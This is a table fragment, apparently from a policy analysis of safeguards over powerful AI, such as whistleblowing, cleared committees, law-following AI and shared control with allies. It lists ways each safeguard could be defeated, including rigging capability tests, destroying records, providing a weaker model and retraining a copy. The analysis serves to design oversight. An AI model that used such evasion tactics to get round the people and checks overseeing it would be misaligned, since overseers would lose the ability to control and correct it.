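|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable later disclosure | Helps eventually | Helps once facts are public | Does not help | Destroy records |
| Notice triggered by capability or use | Helps | Does not help | Helps | Rig tests or relabel the use |
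| Technical staff with access | Helps | Helps a little | Helps | Provide a weaker model |
| Dedicated cleared committee | Helps | Helps if it controls money | Helps a little | Brief only its leaders |
| Protected whistleblowing | Helps | Helps insiders speak | Helps if they speak early | Replace people with AI |
| Board with power to refuse | Helps with technical risks | Helps | Helps | Dismiss members or leave seats empty |
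| Expiring authority | Helps a little | Helps | Helps if renewals are frequent | Attach renewal to an essential bill |
| Law-following AI | Does not help | Bypasses overseers | Helps against illegal orders | Retrain a copy or reinterpret the law |
| Shared control with allies | Helps a little | Helps on major decisions | Helps if they can shut systems down | Treat misuse as an ordinary decision |
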